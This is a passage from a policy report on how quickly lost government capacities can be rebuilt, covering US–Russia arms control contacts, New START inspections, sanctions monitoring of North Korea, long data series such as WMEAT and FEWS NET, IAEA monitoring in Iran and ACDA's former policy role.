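A new inspectorate can borrow experts only from governments willing to lend them, and an arms control agency needs a foreign counterpart to negotiate with. Money helps less in rebuilding these relationships than in rebuilding an agency's other capacities, because each relationship also depends on another government.

### What the relationship consists of

Officials who deal with each other for years get to know one another personally. They also agree on procedures, such as how much notice an inspector must give and who settles a dispute, and each side builds a record of kept promises. A foreign official must also believe that the agency can speak for its government, since the agency's concessions are worthless if the president will ignore them.

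This kind of trust requires each side to be able to predict how the other will behave. An inspector who comes to a locked door knows whom to ask and roughly how long the answer will take. A negotiator can try out a compromise in private and expect the other side not to leak it to the press. Neither side has to take the other's word. The United States and Russia inspected each other's missile bases because they were not prepared to do that.

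| Part of the relationship | What one government can do alone | What it needs from the other |
|---|---|---|
| Known people | Hire experienced negotiators and keep them | Officials who stay as long, and permission for them to meet |
| Agreed procedures | Draft proposals and test them at home | Agreement to the text |
| Kept promises | Keep its own | Promises kept in return, over several years |
| Authority | Give the agency real influence | Foreign officials who notice the influence and believe in it |

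Personal ties disappear faster than staff do, because a pair of counterparts lasts only if both people stay. If each side loses a share r of its people every year, and departures on the two sides are unrelated, the share of pairs left after n years is (1−r)²ⁿ. The State Department's civil service lost 8 per cent of its people a year in the mid-2000s. If both sides lost people at that rate over the almost seven years since the last US–Russian nuclear inspection, each would have kept about 57 per cent of its people, but only about 32 per cent of the pairs would remain. The real share of remaining pairs may well be lower, since diplomats change posts much more often than civil servants.

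### ACDA's credibility abroad

In its 1992 assessment, the Stimson Center found that foreign governments and international organisations with important arms control business were turning to ACDA "less and less". It linked this to the agency's falling status at home. The most influential arms control advisers under Presidents Reagan and Bush had worked at the State Department. Most arms control ambassadors had moved there too, and State was beginning to take over coordinating support for negotiations.

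Foreign diplomats had good reason to deal with whichever agency had influence. If the State Department was going to make the decision, talking to ACDA first only added a step.

If the Stimson Center was right, abolition in 1999 mostly confirmed a loss already under way. Abolition may even have made things simpler for foreign governments, because the office they already preferred now had formal responsibility too.

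But the decline was partial and uneven. ACDA was still ahead of other departments in multilateral diplomacy, according to the Stimson Center. Thomas Graham of ACDA led the American campaign to extend the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely, which its members agreed to do in 1995. ACDA could hardly have led that campaign without some credibility abroad. It probably kept its foreign counterparts longest in the fields where it still had real influence in Washington.

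### Inspections under New START

New START came into force in February 2011 and let each side make 18 inspections a year. Ten could be at bases with deployed missiles, submarines or bombers, and eight at other sites, such as storage depots. A team flew to an agreed airport and only then named the base it wanted to see. The hosts stopped moving missiles there, told the inspectors how many warheads each missile carried and let them choose a missile to check. The hosts then opened the front of that missile, with the warheads under covers, so that the inspectors could count them without learning their design.

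The two countries carried out 328 inspections before March 2020. The treaty allowed 36 a year between them, or 324 over nine years, so both sides used practically their whole quota. The same people met repeatedly, as visitors and as hosts, and a joint commission usually met twice a year to sort out problems with the procedures.

In March 2020 the United States and Russia stopped inspections because of the COVID-19 pandemic. Neither had broken a promise, and they went on exchanging data and notifications about their weapons. But restarting inspections required a new agreement on health rules and travel, and Russia invaded Ukraine before they reached one. In August 2022 Russia barred American inspectors from its bases, arguing that sanctions made it hard for its own inspectors to reach the United States.

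The joint commission planned to discuss the problem in Cairo that November. Two weeks beforehand, the arms control commentators Lewis and Stein (2022) asked in *New New START or New Finish?* how anyone could do on-site inspections during a conventional war. Russia called off the meeting the day before it was due to start.

President Putin suspended Russia's participation in New START on 21 February 2023. Russia stopped sending data and most notifications, but said it would stay within the treaty's limits on weapons. The United States called the suspension legally invalid, then withheld its own data and revoked the visas of Russian inspectors.

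The data exchanges and notifications had never paused and continued through the first year of the war, but the inspections, which had paused during the pandemic, never resumed. Keeping a routine going through a crisis seems easier than restarting one during it. The suspension would probably have ended inspections in 2023 anyway, so the two countries may have lost about three years of inspections to the pandemic.

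### The expiry and the next treaty

New START expired on 5 February 2026. In September 2025, Putin had offered to keep observing its main limits for another year. President Trump called this a "good idea", but the United States never formally replied, according to *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty* (Liang, 2026). A few days after the treaty expired, Russia's foreign minister said Russia would stay within the limits as long as the United States did.

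Without inspections, each side has to rely on satellites and intelligence to check whether the other is keeping such a promise, so neither can build much of a record by keeping it. Nikolai Sokov, a former Russian negotiator, thought an informal arrangement would be largely symbolic for this reason and add very little predictability (SAN, *US-Russia treaty capping nuclear warheads lapses. What happens next?*). Lynn Rusten, a former White House arms control official, expects American understanding of the Russian arsenal to "atrophy" (The Pulse of NH, *US-Russia nuclear arms treaty expires as Trump looks to include China*).

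The United States and Russia have restarted inspections before. Inspections under the original START treaty ended when it expired in December 2009, and those under New START began in April 2011, only 16 months later. The first New START inspection came about two years after talks opened in spring 2009. Both presidents wanted a treaty, and both countries still had inspectors who had recently done the work.

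Two years is therefore close to the minimum. By December 2026 neither the United States nor Russia had inspected the other's nuclear bases for 81 months. The Trump administration also wants the next treaty to cover all Russian nuclear weapons, including short-range ones, and to deal with China's growing arsenal. No US–Russian treaty has let inspectors count short-range warheads in storage, so the two sides would have to invent the procedures. China said in February that it would not join nuclear disarmament negotiations at this stage.

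Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov also said in September that a replacement would need "very lengthy, meticulous, and expert-level negotiations" and that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*). His complaint about the delay is somewhat hypocritical, since Russia refused to resume inspections in 2022, but he is right that the negotiations require experts.

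### What contact remains

Very little arms control contact between Russia and the United States is left at the end of 2026. Sergei Ryabkov, a Russian deputy foreign minister, said in October that it consisted only of occasional meetings of senior officials at events such as the UN General Assembly (Миронов (2026), in *В МИД не видят возможности для возобновления диалога с США о стратстабильности*). In November he saw no grounds to expect formal talks, either between the two countries or with China as well, but thought a meeting of the three presidents might be a starting point, according to РИА Новости's *Рябков оценил возможность возобновления диалога по ядерным вооружениям* (2026).

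One routine channel has survived. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, offices in Washington and Moscow that exchange messages in agreed formats at any hour. Under a 1988 agreement, each country uses the centers to give the other at least 24 hours' notice before launching a long-range ballistic missile. When Russia suspended New START, it said it would continue these notices, and its foreign ministry confirmed in August 2026 that it still gives them to the United States on a reciprocal basis (RT's *В МИД России назвали несостоятельным призыв США уведомлять о пусках ракет* (2026)).

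The ministry was responding to an appeal by the United States and 40 other countries for every state to give a day's notice of missile and space launches. Russia already did much of this for the United States, so agreeing should have been easy. Instead, the ministry called the appeal legally unsound and muddled, and said its sponsors had shown complete disrespect for the Conference on Disarmament, the UN-linked negotiating forum in Geneva. The notification routine between the two governments still works, but they can't discuss it without quarrelling.

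Launch notices have lasted because neither side wants the other to mistake a test for an attack, however badly the governments get on. Sending one takes a few duty officers, an agreed form and almost no judgement. But a duty officer can't say privately which concession the president might accept, so the centres that send the notices are not much help in starting a negotiation. If talks succeeded, the centres could carry a new treaty's notifications, which would save some of the work of setting it up.

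### The weapons laboratories

Scientists at American and Russian nuclear weapons laboratories took about six years to build a relationship much closer than today's. In 1988 American and Soviet teams measured each other's nuclear tests, first in Nevada and then in Kazakhstan, to compare methods of checking a limit on the size of tests. In February 1992, two months after the Soviet Union broke up, the directors of the two countries' laboratories began visiting each other's sites. The scientists ran their first joint physics experiments in 1993. The next year the laboratories started a programme to protect Russian plutonium and highly enriched uranium from theft.

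The circumstances were unusually favourable. The Russian laboratories were desperately short of money, and the United States was worried enough about stolen material to pay for much of the work. Money certainly helped the Americans gain access, but the scientists had also spent their careers on the same problems, so they could judge each other's competence quickly. Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos in 1992, went on to make more than 50 trips to Russia.

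As Russia's finances recovered and its relations with the United States worsened, its government had less reason to continue the two countries' joint security work. It ended most of that work at the end of 2014 and suspended an agreement on nuclear research in 2016. The scientists were still on good terms, but they could not work together without their governments' permission.

A physicist who was 40 at the time of the first visits is now 74. Some of these people could still introduce their successors to each other, which might save a year or two. But most of the relationships would have to start again, and they would probably not develop faster than they did in the early 1990s.

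### The North Korea panel and its replacement

The UN Security Council set up a panel of experts in 2009 to monitor the sanctions on North Korea's nuclear and missile programmes. From 2013 it had eight members, including a Russian and a Chinese expert. In March 2024 Russia vetoed the panel's renewal while China abstained, and the panel closed at the end of April.

Eleven states, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team (MSMT) that October. It published its first report in May 2025, seven months after forming and 13 months after the panel closed. The 29-page report covered military cooperation between Russia and North Korea, according to the Butler Eagle.

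| | UN panel | Monitoring team |
|---|---|---|
| Members | Eight experts, including a Russian and a Chinese | Eleven governments, without Russia or China |
| Authority | A Security Council mandate | Its members' own decision |
| Reports | Two a year, on the sanctions as a whole | Three in two years, each on one subject |

The team replaced much of the panel's work within about a year. Its member states have intelligence services and can act on the findings. In October 2026 the eleven states and the European Union welcomed new American, Australian and EU sanctions over North Korea's cyber activities and overseas workers (The Korea Times, *N. Korea slams multination statement backing anti-Pyongyang sanctions as 'strategic failure'*, 2026).

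The team is also free of Russian pressure. In 2018 the United States accused Russia of forcing changes to one of the panel's reports. Despite Russian membership, the panel still documented several Russian violations in its last report, which ran to about 600 pages (Kenyon (2026), in *Russia and China Block Panel of Experts on Iran*). Those findings may well be why Russia closed the panel.

The loss of Russia and China is easiest to see in the team's latest report, MSMT's *The DPRK's Use of Overseas Labour to Violate and Evade UN Sanctions* (2026). It estimates that 35,600 to 101,280 people from North Korea (the DPRK) are working abroad, in breach of a 2017 ban that Russia and China both voted for. China has 20,000 to 70,000 of them and Russia 15,000 to 30,000, so about 98 per cent are in the two countries the team most needs as counterparts. The team warned 35 countries before publishing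 and printed the useful replies, but it relies on its members' own information and open sources.

The highest figure in the estimate for China is three and a half times the lowest. Chinese officials could narrow the range by checking work permits and dormitories. They may not have done this for the old panel either, so the width of the range is not all due to the veto. But the panel did give its experts a recognised reason to ask, and both governments had a colleague on it who could explain the question.

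The team also has less standing at the UN. Some Security Council members seem to feel that it lacks the authority of a body the Council created itself, according to Security Council Report's *May 2026 Monthly Forecast* (2026). North Korea calls the team a "ghost group" (Hou, *North Korea denounces MSMT as 'ghost group' over its overseas labor findings*, 2026), though it would presumably reject any body that reported its violations. Even the team's eleven members ask the Council to bring back the old panel with the same strength and structure, in a statement reposted in Mr. Sanctions' *Joint Statement on Sanctions Evasion by North Korean Laborers* (2026).

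It is less clear how much the change has helped North Korea. A human rights group in Seoul reported in June 2026 that banned exports of coal and minerals had rebounded without UN oversight, using a shipping network that runs through China and Russia (AsiaOne's *North Korea's sanctioned coal trade rebounds as UN monitoring lapses* (2026)). The panel's closure may have contributed. But Russia closed the panel because it had already turned against enforcing the sanctions, and that shift would have helped the coal trade even if the panel had continued.

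The UN could probably recruit eight experts and reopen the panel within a year if Russia and China consented. Their consent looks less likely than it did in 2024. On 17 September 2026 Russia vetoed the renewal of a similar panel on Iran, and this time China joined it. Eleven members voted in favour and two abstained, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session*. Western governments could set up a monitoring team for Iran in a few months, as they did for North Korea, but Russia and China would be missing from that team too.

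## Long data series

A rebuilt agency can hire staff and win back foreign counterparts, but it cannot go back and measure what happened while it was closed. With funding, it can restart a data series within months, but how much of the old series' value it recovers depends on what happened to the archive, how long the gap lasted and whether the new staff measure in the same way.

### Three kinds of loss

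Copying files protects only the existing archive, by keeping old measurements from disappearing or becoming impossible to find. Copies are cheap, so a government can make them on the day it closes an agency. It should also copy the staff's notes on how they took each measurement, since the figures are hard to use without them.

When nobody collects data for a period, the gap can be filled later only if the events left a trace. A country's published military budget for 2023 will still be on record in 2030, and a satellite picture of a wheat field stays in the operator's files. But nobody can find out the price of maize in a village market last March unless someone wrote it down at the time.

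The third kind of loss is a change of method, after which the figures continue but no longer measure the same thing. Responsible Statecraft's *Where are our weapons going* gives an example from an annual American report on commercial arms sales. The report showed that in 2008 American companies supplied Colombia with 325 non-automatic firearms worth $1,869,129, or about $5,750 each. The 2021 edition gives about 3,247 guns "and/or gun-related items" worth $789,953, or about $240 each. The newer figure presumably includes many cheap parts, so nobody can tell from the two figures whether gun sales rose or fell.

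An agency can repair a break in a data series by recalculating the old figures from the original records, or by running the old and new methods side by side for a few years to measure the difference. The second option works only if the old method is still in use, which it won't be after a closure. People who test AI systems have a similar problem when they replace one test with another.

### What a long series is worth

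The value of a series for detecting trends grows much faster than its length. Suppose an agency measures something once a year with a typical error of σ (sigma), and that the errors are equal in size and independent of each other. If it fits a straight line through n years of results, the uncertainty of the yearly trend is

σ√(12/(n(n²−1)))

If annual measurements have independent errors with standard deviation σ, the standard error of a fitted linear trend is 0.110σ per year for a ten-year series and 0.0137σ per year for a forty-year series. Ten new annual points therefore give about eight times the uncertainty of forty, because they are fewer and cover a shorter period.

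Suppose annual measurements vary around the trend with a standard deviation (σ) of 10 units, and the true trend is a rise of half a unit a year. With ten years of data, the uncertainty in the estimated trend is more than twice the trend itself, so the agency can't distinguish the rise from no change. With forty years, the uncertainty is less than a third of the trend.

The same method shows what is lost when an agency closes. In the table, an agency measures for 30 years, closes for four, then reopens and measures for another ten.

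| Data available | Uncertainty of the yearly trend, if σ is 10 |
|---|---|
| The ten new years only, because the archive is lost | 1.101 |
| All 44 years, as if the agency had never closed | 0.119 |
| 30 old years and ten new ones, with the same method | 0.123 |
| 30 old years and ten new ones, with a method that shifts every reading by an unknown amount | 0.207 |

If the old data and method survive, the four-year gap raises the uncertainty by only about 3 per cent. Losing the archive makes the uncertainty about nine times as large. Changing the method does much less harm than losing the archive, at least for measuring a steady trend.

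If a danger jumped while the agency was closed, and the reopened agency measures it with a new method, the jump will look exactly like the effect of the change in method. Whether the danger jumped is often what a government most wants to know when it reopens an agency.

Spending more helps only a little if the archive is gone. A new agency could measure every month instead of every year, which would cut its uncertainty about the trend after ten years to about 0.32, still more than twice that of forty annual points. That figure is optimistic, because errors in neighbouring months are rarely independent. A lost series used to detect slow trends therefore takes about as long to rebuild as it took to collect.

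Real data are messier than this example because errors often persist from one year to the next and trends change direction. If the danger itself has changed, forty years of earlier data may be of little use in predicting where it is heading. The calculation also covers only one use of a series, estimating a long-term trend. A four-year gap that hardly affects that estimate can still leave no record of what happened in those years.

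### The arms statistics that outlived ACDA

ACDA's *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers* (WMEAT) is a rare case of a data series that continued for more than 22 years after its agency was abolished. ACDA began it in the 1960s as a convenient reference on countries' military spending, arms transfers, armed forces and economies.

In April 1994 Congress made publishing the report a legal duty of ACDA's director. When Congress abolished the agency, it transferred that duty to the Secretary of State (US Code, *Public annual report on world military expenditures and arms transfers*, 2018). The transfer took effect with the merger in April 1999.

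After the merger, the State Department published the 27th edition of *World Military Expenditures and Arms Transfers* (WMEAT), with figures for 172 countries from 1987 to 1997 (State Department's *New Report Shows Upswing in Military Spending, Arms Transfers*). From that edition, WMEAT 1998, to the 38th, WMEAT 2021, the department produced 12 editions, half as many as an annual report would have had. The 37th was WMEAT 2019 (State Department's *Department of State Announces Publication of 37th edition of World Military Expenditures*, 2020), and there was no WMEAT 2020.

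The missing editions left few permanent gaps in the data, because each edition covered 11 years and readers could usually find a skipped year in a later one. The department could collect those figures later because other people had kept the underlying records.

Congress repealed the reporting duty on 27 December 2021, in that year's defence authorisation act. The State Department posted the 38th edition the same month, with data for 2009 to 2019. In a notice of 18 August 2022, *Department of State Announces Publication of 38th and Final Edition* (2022), the department confirmed that it would no longer produce the series, "consistent with" the repeal, and added that all the old editions were still on its website.

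The department could have continued the series after the repeal, but it stopped as soon as it was free to, which suggests that the legal duty had been keeping the series going. A statute protected WMEAT far better than it protected OTA, probably because WMEAT's statute placed the duty on a department that Congress was funding anyway.

Critics saw the closure as part of a wider retreat from openness about American arms sales. Jeff Abramson of the Arms Control Association told Responsible Statecraft that the report had once been "the model for transparency around the world". But experts also said, according to the same article, that the report tended to overcount military sales in misleading ways.

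The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, replied that the State Department had taken all its data from public sources and that other organisations publish similar figures. The best known is the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI). Cato also argued that the report's figures were three years old, too late to help anyone follow weapons to Ukraine. The lag was closer to two years, since the department posted the 2019 figures in December 2021, but that is still too slow for following a war. Cato accepted that losing a regular source harmed transparency.

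For military spending, Cato's reply is strong. SIPRI (2026) has published world totals for 1988 to 2025, with a 2025 total of $2,887 billion. The series has a permanent gap in 1991, the year the Soviet Union broke up, because SIPRI has no Soviet figure for that year. SIPRI also leaves some countries, including North Korea, Cuba and the United Arab Emirates, out of its regional totals.

WMEAT and SIPRI define military spending differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Military Spending by Foreign Nations* explains that, for many countries, WMEAT reported what the defence ministry spent. SIPRI counts financial military aid as spending by the donor, and its figure for the United States fell by 7.5 per cent in 2025 mainly because such aid dropped sharply. A researcher who switched from WMEAT to SIPRI in 2020 could therefore mistake a difference in definitions for a real change. Mixing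 editions of SIPRI's data is also risky, because SIPRI revises past figures and each edition replaces all the data it published before.

Researchers can repair some of these breaks because several organisations measured the same countries in the same years. The Global Military Spending Dataset combines 76 sets of spending figures and uses a statistical model to estimate missing values and allow for measurement error (ICPSR's *New tool enables more robust research on world military spending* (2026)). The estimates are useful, but they are not observations and depend on measurements from enough of the surrounding years.

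WMEAT would probably be easy to revive. The old editions survive, and a small team could collect most of the missing years from published budgets, perhaps within a year or two. The main obstacle would be information that governments have stopped publishing. SIPRI estimates that the classified share of Russia's national defence budget rose from 73 per cent in 2024 to about 79 per cent in 2025.

### The famine warnings that stopped in 2025

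The Famine Early Warning Systems Network (FEWS NET) shows how fast a data series can restart when its staff and methods survive. The US government created it in 1985 after famines in East and West Africa. It tracks drought, crops and food prices in about 30 countries and forecasts where people will go hungry, so that aid groups can send food in time. The US Agency for International Development (USAID) funded it, and the contractor Chemonics managed it.

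| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 27 January 2025 | Chemonics receives an order to stop work |
| 29 or 30 January | The website goes offline |
| Mid-April | Parts of the network start to return |
| Late June | The website reopens with a new global analysis |
| October | Planned return of reporting from all countries |

Sources differ by a day on when the website went offline. Eco-Business' *Global hunger monitor faces ‘large gap’ after US aid cuts* puts it two days after the order, while *USAID-funded famine early warning system goes offline due to aid freeze* (Chase-Lubitz, 2025) puts it on the Thursday, a day later. Either way, the public went without the website for almost five months. The US Geological Survey ran a substitute site with limited information.

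Tanya Boudreau, who leads the team that combines and analyses the network's information, said the shutdown was the only time FEWS NET had ever been offline (GBH, *In 1985 famine led to Live Aid and a U.S. alert plan*, 2025). If the network met its October target, rebuilding took about six months from the first restarts in April.

Six months is very fast compared with how long a risk agency's other capacities take to rebuild. FEWS NET kept its contractors, and at least some of its experienced people came back. During the shutdown, the Texas television station KVIA described Boudreau as the project's former manager, but by August 2025 she was working there again. However, the network lost its parent agency. USAID was being dismantled, and management was due to move to the State Department, according to Devex's *FEWS NET, once USAID’s flagship famine warning system, is back online*.

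A gap of a few months hardly matters to someone studying forty years of hunger. Satellite images of rainfall and crops from early 2025 still exist, but local prices for those months are lost wherever nobody else recorded them. The gap mattered more to aid groups deciding where to send food that spring, because forecasts published in June came too late to help them.

The restart was also less secure than it looked. In August 2026 the network stopped posting data on Afghanistan, Somalia and Yemen, then announced that it would resume in September (NPR, *Whatever happened to the U.S. famine alert system that Trump shut down*, 2026). Boudreau had listed all three among the most acutely food insecure countries in the world.

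### What inspectors can no longer know about Iran

The IAEA still exists, so its work in Iran shows how losing access affects a data series when an agency keeps its other capacities. In September 2025 the IAEA still had 122 inspectors approved for Iran, a binding safeguards agreement and funding pledged until the following January, but it could not enter most of the places it needed to inspect.

The IAEA lost what it calls "continuity of knowledge", an unbroken and trustworthy record of nuclear material and equipment. Inspectors start the record by measuring the material, then maintain it with seals, cameras and repeat visits so they don't have to remeasure everything each time.

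According to Bean, Blair and Pickett's *Attaining and Maintaining a Continuity of Knowledge to Draw Safeguards Conclusions*, confidence in a safeguards record is highest just after a measurement, falls over time and rises again with each check. If diverting reactor fuel to a weapon would take 12 months, inspectors should check the fuel at least every six months. If confidence falls too low, they have to verify everything again.

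Their model multiplies together the confidence in each part of a monitoring method, such as how recent the last check was and whether the seal is intact. If two parts have confidences of 90 and 80 per cent, confidence in the whole method is 72 per cent. If any part fails completely, it falls to zero, so they recommend using several methods at once.

Full re-verification works for things that inspectors can still find. They can weigh a stock of uranium again after a long absence. But counting the centrifuges (the machines that enrich uranium) in a known plant doesn't show how many others Iran made while nobody was watching.

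The record of Iran's centrifuges broke down in stages. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran accepted close monitoring in return for relief from sanctions. The United States withdrew in 2018, and in February 2021 Iran stopped carrying out its side of the agreement altogether. For the next 15 months the IAEA's cameras kept recording, and the recordings were stored in Iran so that inspectors might use them later.

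This was a sensible way to limit the damage, but it was fragile. The equipment needed servicing every three months, and by September 2021 Iran was not answering requests for access, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Report on Iran Raises Serious Concerns About Monitoring*. Iran had also removed four cameras from a workshop after a reported attack there. By June 2022 lost data had made it impossible to recover a full record of how many centrifuge parts Iran had produced since February 2021. The IAEA (2022) still thought the surviving recordings would help it check whether Iran's declarations were consistent.

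In June 2022, at Iran's request, the IAEA took down 27 cameras and its automatic monitors. Three months later, its report *Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022) set out what rebuilding the record would require. Iran would have to hand over all its records, and inspectors would have to check them, apply extra measures and confirm that the stored recordings were complete. Even then, "considerable challenges would remain" in confirming the stocks of centrifuges and heavy water, which some reactors use.

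By September 2025, the IAEA had concluded that it could not recover continuity of knowledge about centrifuges and their parts, heavy water and uranium ore concentrate in Iran (*Verification and monitoring in the Islamic Republic of Iran*, 2025). The agency has a reason to stress its losses, because it wants Iran to let it back in. But its assessment became more pessimistic only as the gap grew and data disappeared, which makes it more believable.

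In June 2025 Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites, and the IAEA also lost track of the uranium. It estimates that when the attacks began on 13 June, Iran had 440.9 kilograms enriched to up to 60 per cent, which needs little further enrichment to reach the 90 per cent used in weapons. Inspectors had verified 432.9 kilograms of this, according to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026).

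The IAEA calls this loss urgent but has not called it permanent, since inspectors could in principle find and weigh the uranium. Rafael Grossi, the agency's head, has said the stockpile could be enough for as many as ten bombs. If inspectors found nine tenths of it, the missing tenth could be enough for a bomb, and they might never learn whether it was buried under rubble or hidden.

Inspectors cannot answer such questions from satellite images. In early 2026 the IAEA saw regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels at Isfahan where Iran had stored highly enriched uranium, but it could not tell from the images what the vehicles were carrying.

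The IAEA has no baseline for an enrichment plant at Isfahan because its inspectors have never visited it. Iran told the agency about the plant on 12 June 2025, and inspectors planned to visit the next day, when the bombing began. The IAEA still doesn't know exactly where the plant is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). UNMOVIC, by contrast, could compare Iraq's sites in 2002 with what UNSCOM had seen there.

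A missing baseline also makes diplomacy harder. Crisis Group reported that in June 2022, after the cameras were removed, Grossi warned that no one could enter an agreement "without knowing what your baseline is". A limit on centrifuges, for example, is hard to enforce if nobody knows how many Iran has.

The IAEA regained some access, and by November 2025 its inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites (IAEA 2025). Iran ended the agreement on inspections that month. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have visited only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, most recently in September.

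By early December 2026 the IAEA had not checked Iran's highly enriched uranium for almost 18 months, although its guidelines call for monthly checks. On 19 November the United States, Britain, France and Germany accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). Iran says it will resume its obligations when conditions permit, but cannot discuss monitoring while the American president threatens further attacks (Associated Press, *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, 2026). The IAEA says it is ready to return at short notice.

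## A standing seat in policy debates

An agency can have experts, foreign contacts and good data and still have no effect on policy if nobody asks for its view before the government decides. A standing seat should prevent that. Most of the formal rights that make up a seat are among the fastest capacities to restore, because a president can create them in a day. But the next president can cancel them just as quickly, and an order can't make other officials listen to the agency.

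### The parts of a seat

American decisions on arms control usually pass through the National Security Council, where the president meets the vice president, the secretaries of state and defence and a few others. Two committees of senior officials prepare the Council's decisions. Below them, working groups from several departments do the detailed work.

| Part of the seat | What it allows | How to get it |
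|---|---|---|
| Invitation | Attending when the subject comes up | A directive, in a day |
| Right to dissent | Sending a disagreement up to the president | A directive, in a day |
| Direct access | Reaching the president without another official's permission | A directive, in a day |
| Agenda power | Calling a meeting or raising an issue | A directive, in a day |
| Standing | Having others take the advice seriously | Respected people, a record of good advice and a president who is interested |

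The formal rights are much less useful to an official who reports to another member of the Council. In 2008 Thomas Graham told a hearing, published as the U.S. Senate's *National Security Bureaucracy for Arms Control, Counterproliferation, and Nonproliferation* (2009), that it "defies human nature" to expect an official to vote against the Secretary of State, who has a say in that official's performance review.

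Norman Wulf, who worked at the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) from 1985 to 1999 and then at the State Department, described another problem at the same hearing. A department settles its disagreements before a meeting and presents one position, so if its arms control officials lose the internal argument, other departments may never hear their view. An independent agency brings its own position to every meeting, from the working groups up to the Council.

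Wulf also found that a small agency left more time for the work itself. He spent perhaps 10 per cent of his time at ACDA keeping his superiors informed, compared with probably 40 per cent in a similar job at State.

### What ACDA won in 1997 and 1998

In December 1996 the White House told John Holum, ACDA's director, that the agency could no longer be independent. Holum asked his closest advisers whether to negotiate or fight, and they all chose to negotiate, according to Graham. Congress opposed the agency, nobody in the White House supported it and few outside groups took much interest.

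ACDA still had some leverage. The president's options would include keeping ACDA independent, so the agency could make a final case for independence if State offered too little. Secretary of State Madeleine Albright also cared about arms control and wanted to bring the president a recommendation that everyone supported. ACDA took its opening position from a 1961 Senate bill that would have placed an independent arms control agency inside the State Department. The two sides finished negotiating on 18 April 1997.

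| What ACDA wanted | What it got |
|---|---|
| A place at every Council meeting on its subjects | Invitations to the Council and both senior committees |
| A vote separate from the Secretary of State's | Albright's agreement |
| Direct communication with the president | Memos sent through the Secretary |
| The chair of the arms control and non-proliferation working groups | The non-proliferation chair, and the right to call a meeting of the arms control group |
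| Authority over all of State's arms control work | Nearly all of it; State's European bureau kept the lead on a treaty limiting conventional forces until at least 1999 |
| An independent verification staff | A separate office, which Congress later had State turn into a bureau |
| A separate legal office | A dedicated lawyer within State's legal office |

Access to the president was especially difficult, because at State only the Secretary had a right to it. Under the compromise, a new Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security could write to the president, even to dissent, but only through the Secretary, who had to forward the memo and could add comments.

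ACDA then asked for a presidential directive because it wanted the terms to bind later administrations. The White House asked why the president's public announcement was not enough. President Clinton issued the directive, PDD-65, on 23 June 1998, 14 months after the negotiations ended.

Under PDD-65, as Graham quotes it, the Under Secretary "shall be invited" to Council meetings on arms control, non-proliferation and disarmament. *Foreign Affairs Reorganization* (1998), a short summary by the Federation of American Scientists, adds that the invitations were at the president's discretion and mentions no separate vote. If the summary is complete, the directive was weaker than the deal Albright and Holum had made.

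Congress put a similar right into the law that merged ACDA into State. The law let the Under Secretary attend Council meetings, but only "at the President's direction", according to *Report on Securing the Nonproliferation Capability of the Department of State* (Wulf, Rust and Ward, 2008).

Spurgeon Keeny, a former deputy director of ACDA, wrote in the Arms Control Association's *In Memoriam* (1997) that the arrangement might work with the officials then in office but "cannot long endure". State would control the budget, staff and congressional relations of the people who were supposed to disagree with it.

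### How the rights fell into disuse

Wulf recalled that the new system worked only "sort of" well even in Clinton's last years. On 13 February 2001, 24 days after taking office, President George W. Bush signed *Organization of the National Security Council System* (2001), a directive that replaced all earlier presidential guidance on how the Council was organised. It does not mention PDD-65 but almost certainly cancelled it, although ACDA had wanted a directive that would bind later presidents.

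Under Bush's directive, no arms control official had a regular place on the Council or its senior committees, although the president could still invite one. The national security adviser would choose who chaired the groups on arms control and proliferation, so the State Department lost its guaranteed chair.

The right in the merger law survived. In October 2004, the U.S. State Department's web page *Under Secretary for Arms Control and International Security* still listed attendance at Council meetings and the right to reach the president through the Secretary. According to a later department page, the title of senior adviser to the president was still in use in January 2019. The statute therefore preserved the formal seat much longer than the directive had, but the president could still ignore it.

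Graham believed that none of Bush's under secretaries had ever used the right to go to the president. Wulf and colleagues also report that the administration did not embrace the Under Secretary's advisory role. Graham thought the arrangement could have worked only if under secretaries had used their rights often enough for everyone to expect them to.

But an under secretary who doesn't use these rights may still have influence. John Bolton, the first to hold the post under Bush, had close ties to the vice president's office, according to Andrew Semmel, a former State official who also testified. Bolton probably had little need for a special route to the president.

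Graham's main complaint was about policy. He objected that Bush had appointed people who did not believe in arms control, and that the United States had then abandoned the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which restricted missile defences, and given up on ratifying a ban on nuclear tests. An independent ACDA might not have resisted these decisions, because Bush would have chosen its director too. Early in the Reagan administration, when ACDA was still independent, it usually sided with Pentagon officials who wanted to block agreements, according to Krepon.

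The State Department thought that integration had given its arms control officials more influence. Patricia McNerney, the acting head of the bureau that State had created by merging two others in 2005, told the Senate hearing that Secretary Condoleezza Rice took the Under Secretary along when she discussed these subjects with the president. McNerney's staff also worked closely with the diplomats handling Iran and North Korea. An outside agency might not have had this influence. But it depends on the Secretary wanting the advice, so it is little help to an official who thinks the Secretary is wrong.

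By March 2026, the post had grown to cover five bureaus and three offices, with a combined annual budget of $9.1 billion. DiNanno, the current under secretary, told senators that month that arms control was "only one part of my portfolio".

### Whether the seat changed decisions

ACDA's supporters usually give the Non-Proliferation Treaty as their best example. In the 1960s the State Department wanted a nuclear force shared with NATO allies, which Soviet leaders saw as a way of giving West Germany access to nuclear weapons. ACDA wanted a treaty to stop such weapons from spreading, and Graham says it promoted the idea "almost single-handedly" within the executive branch. Keeny makes the more modest claim that ACDA's persistence gave President Johnson the opportunity to go ahead with the treaty despite objections from major allies.

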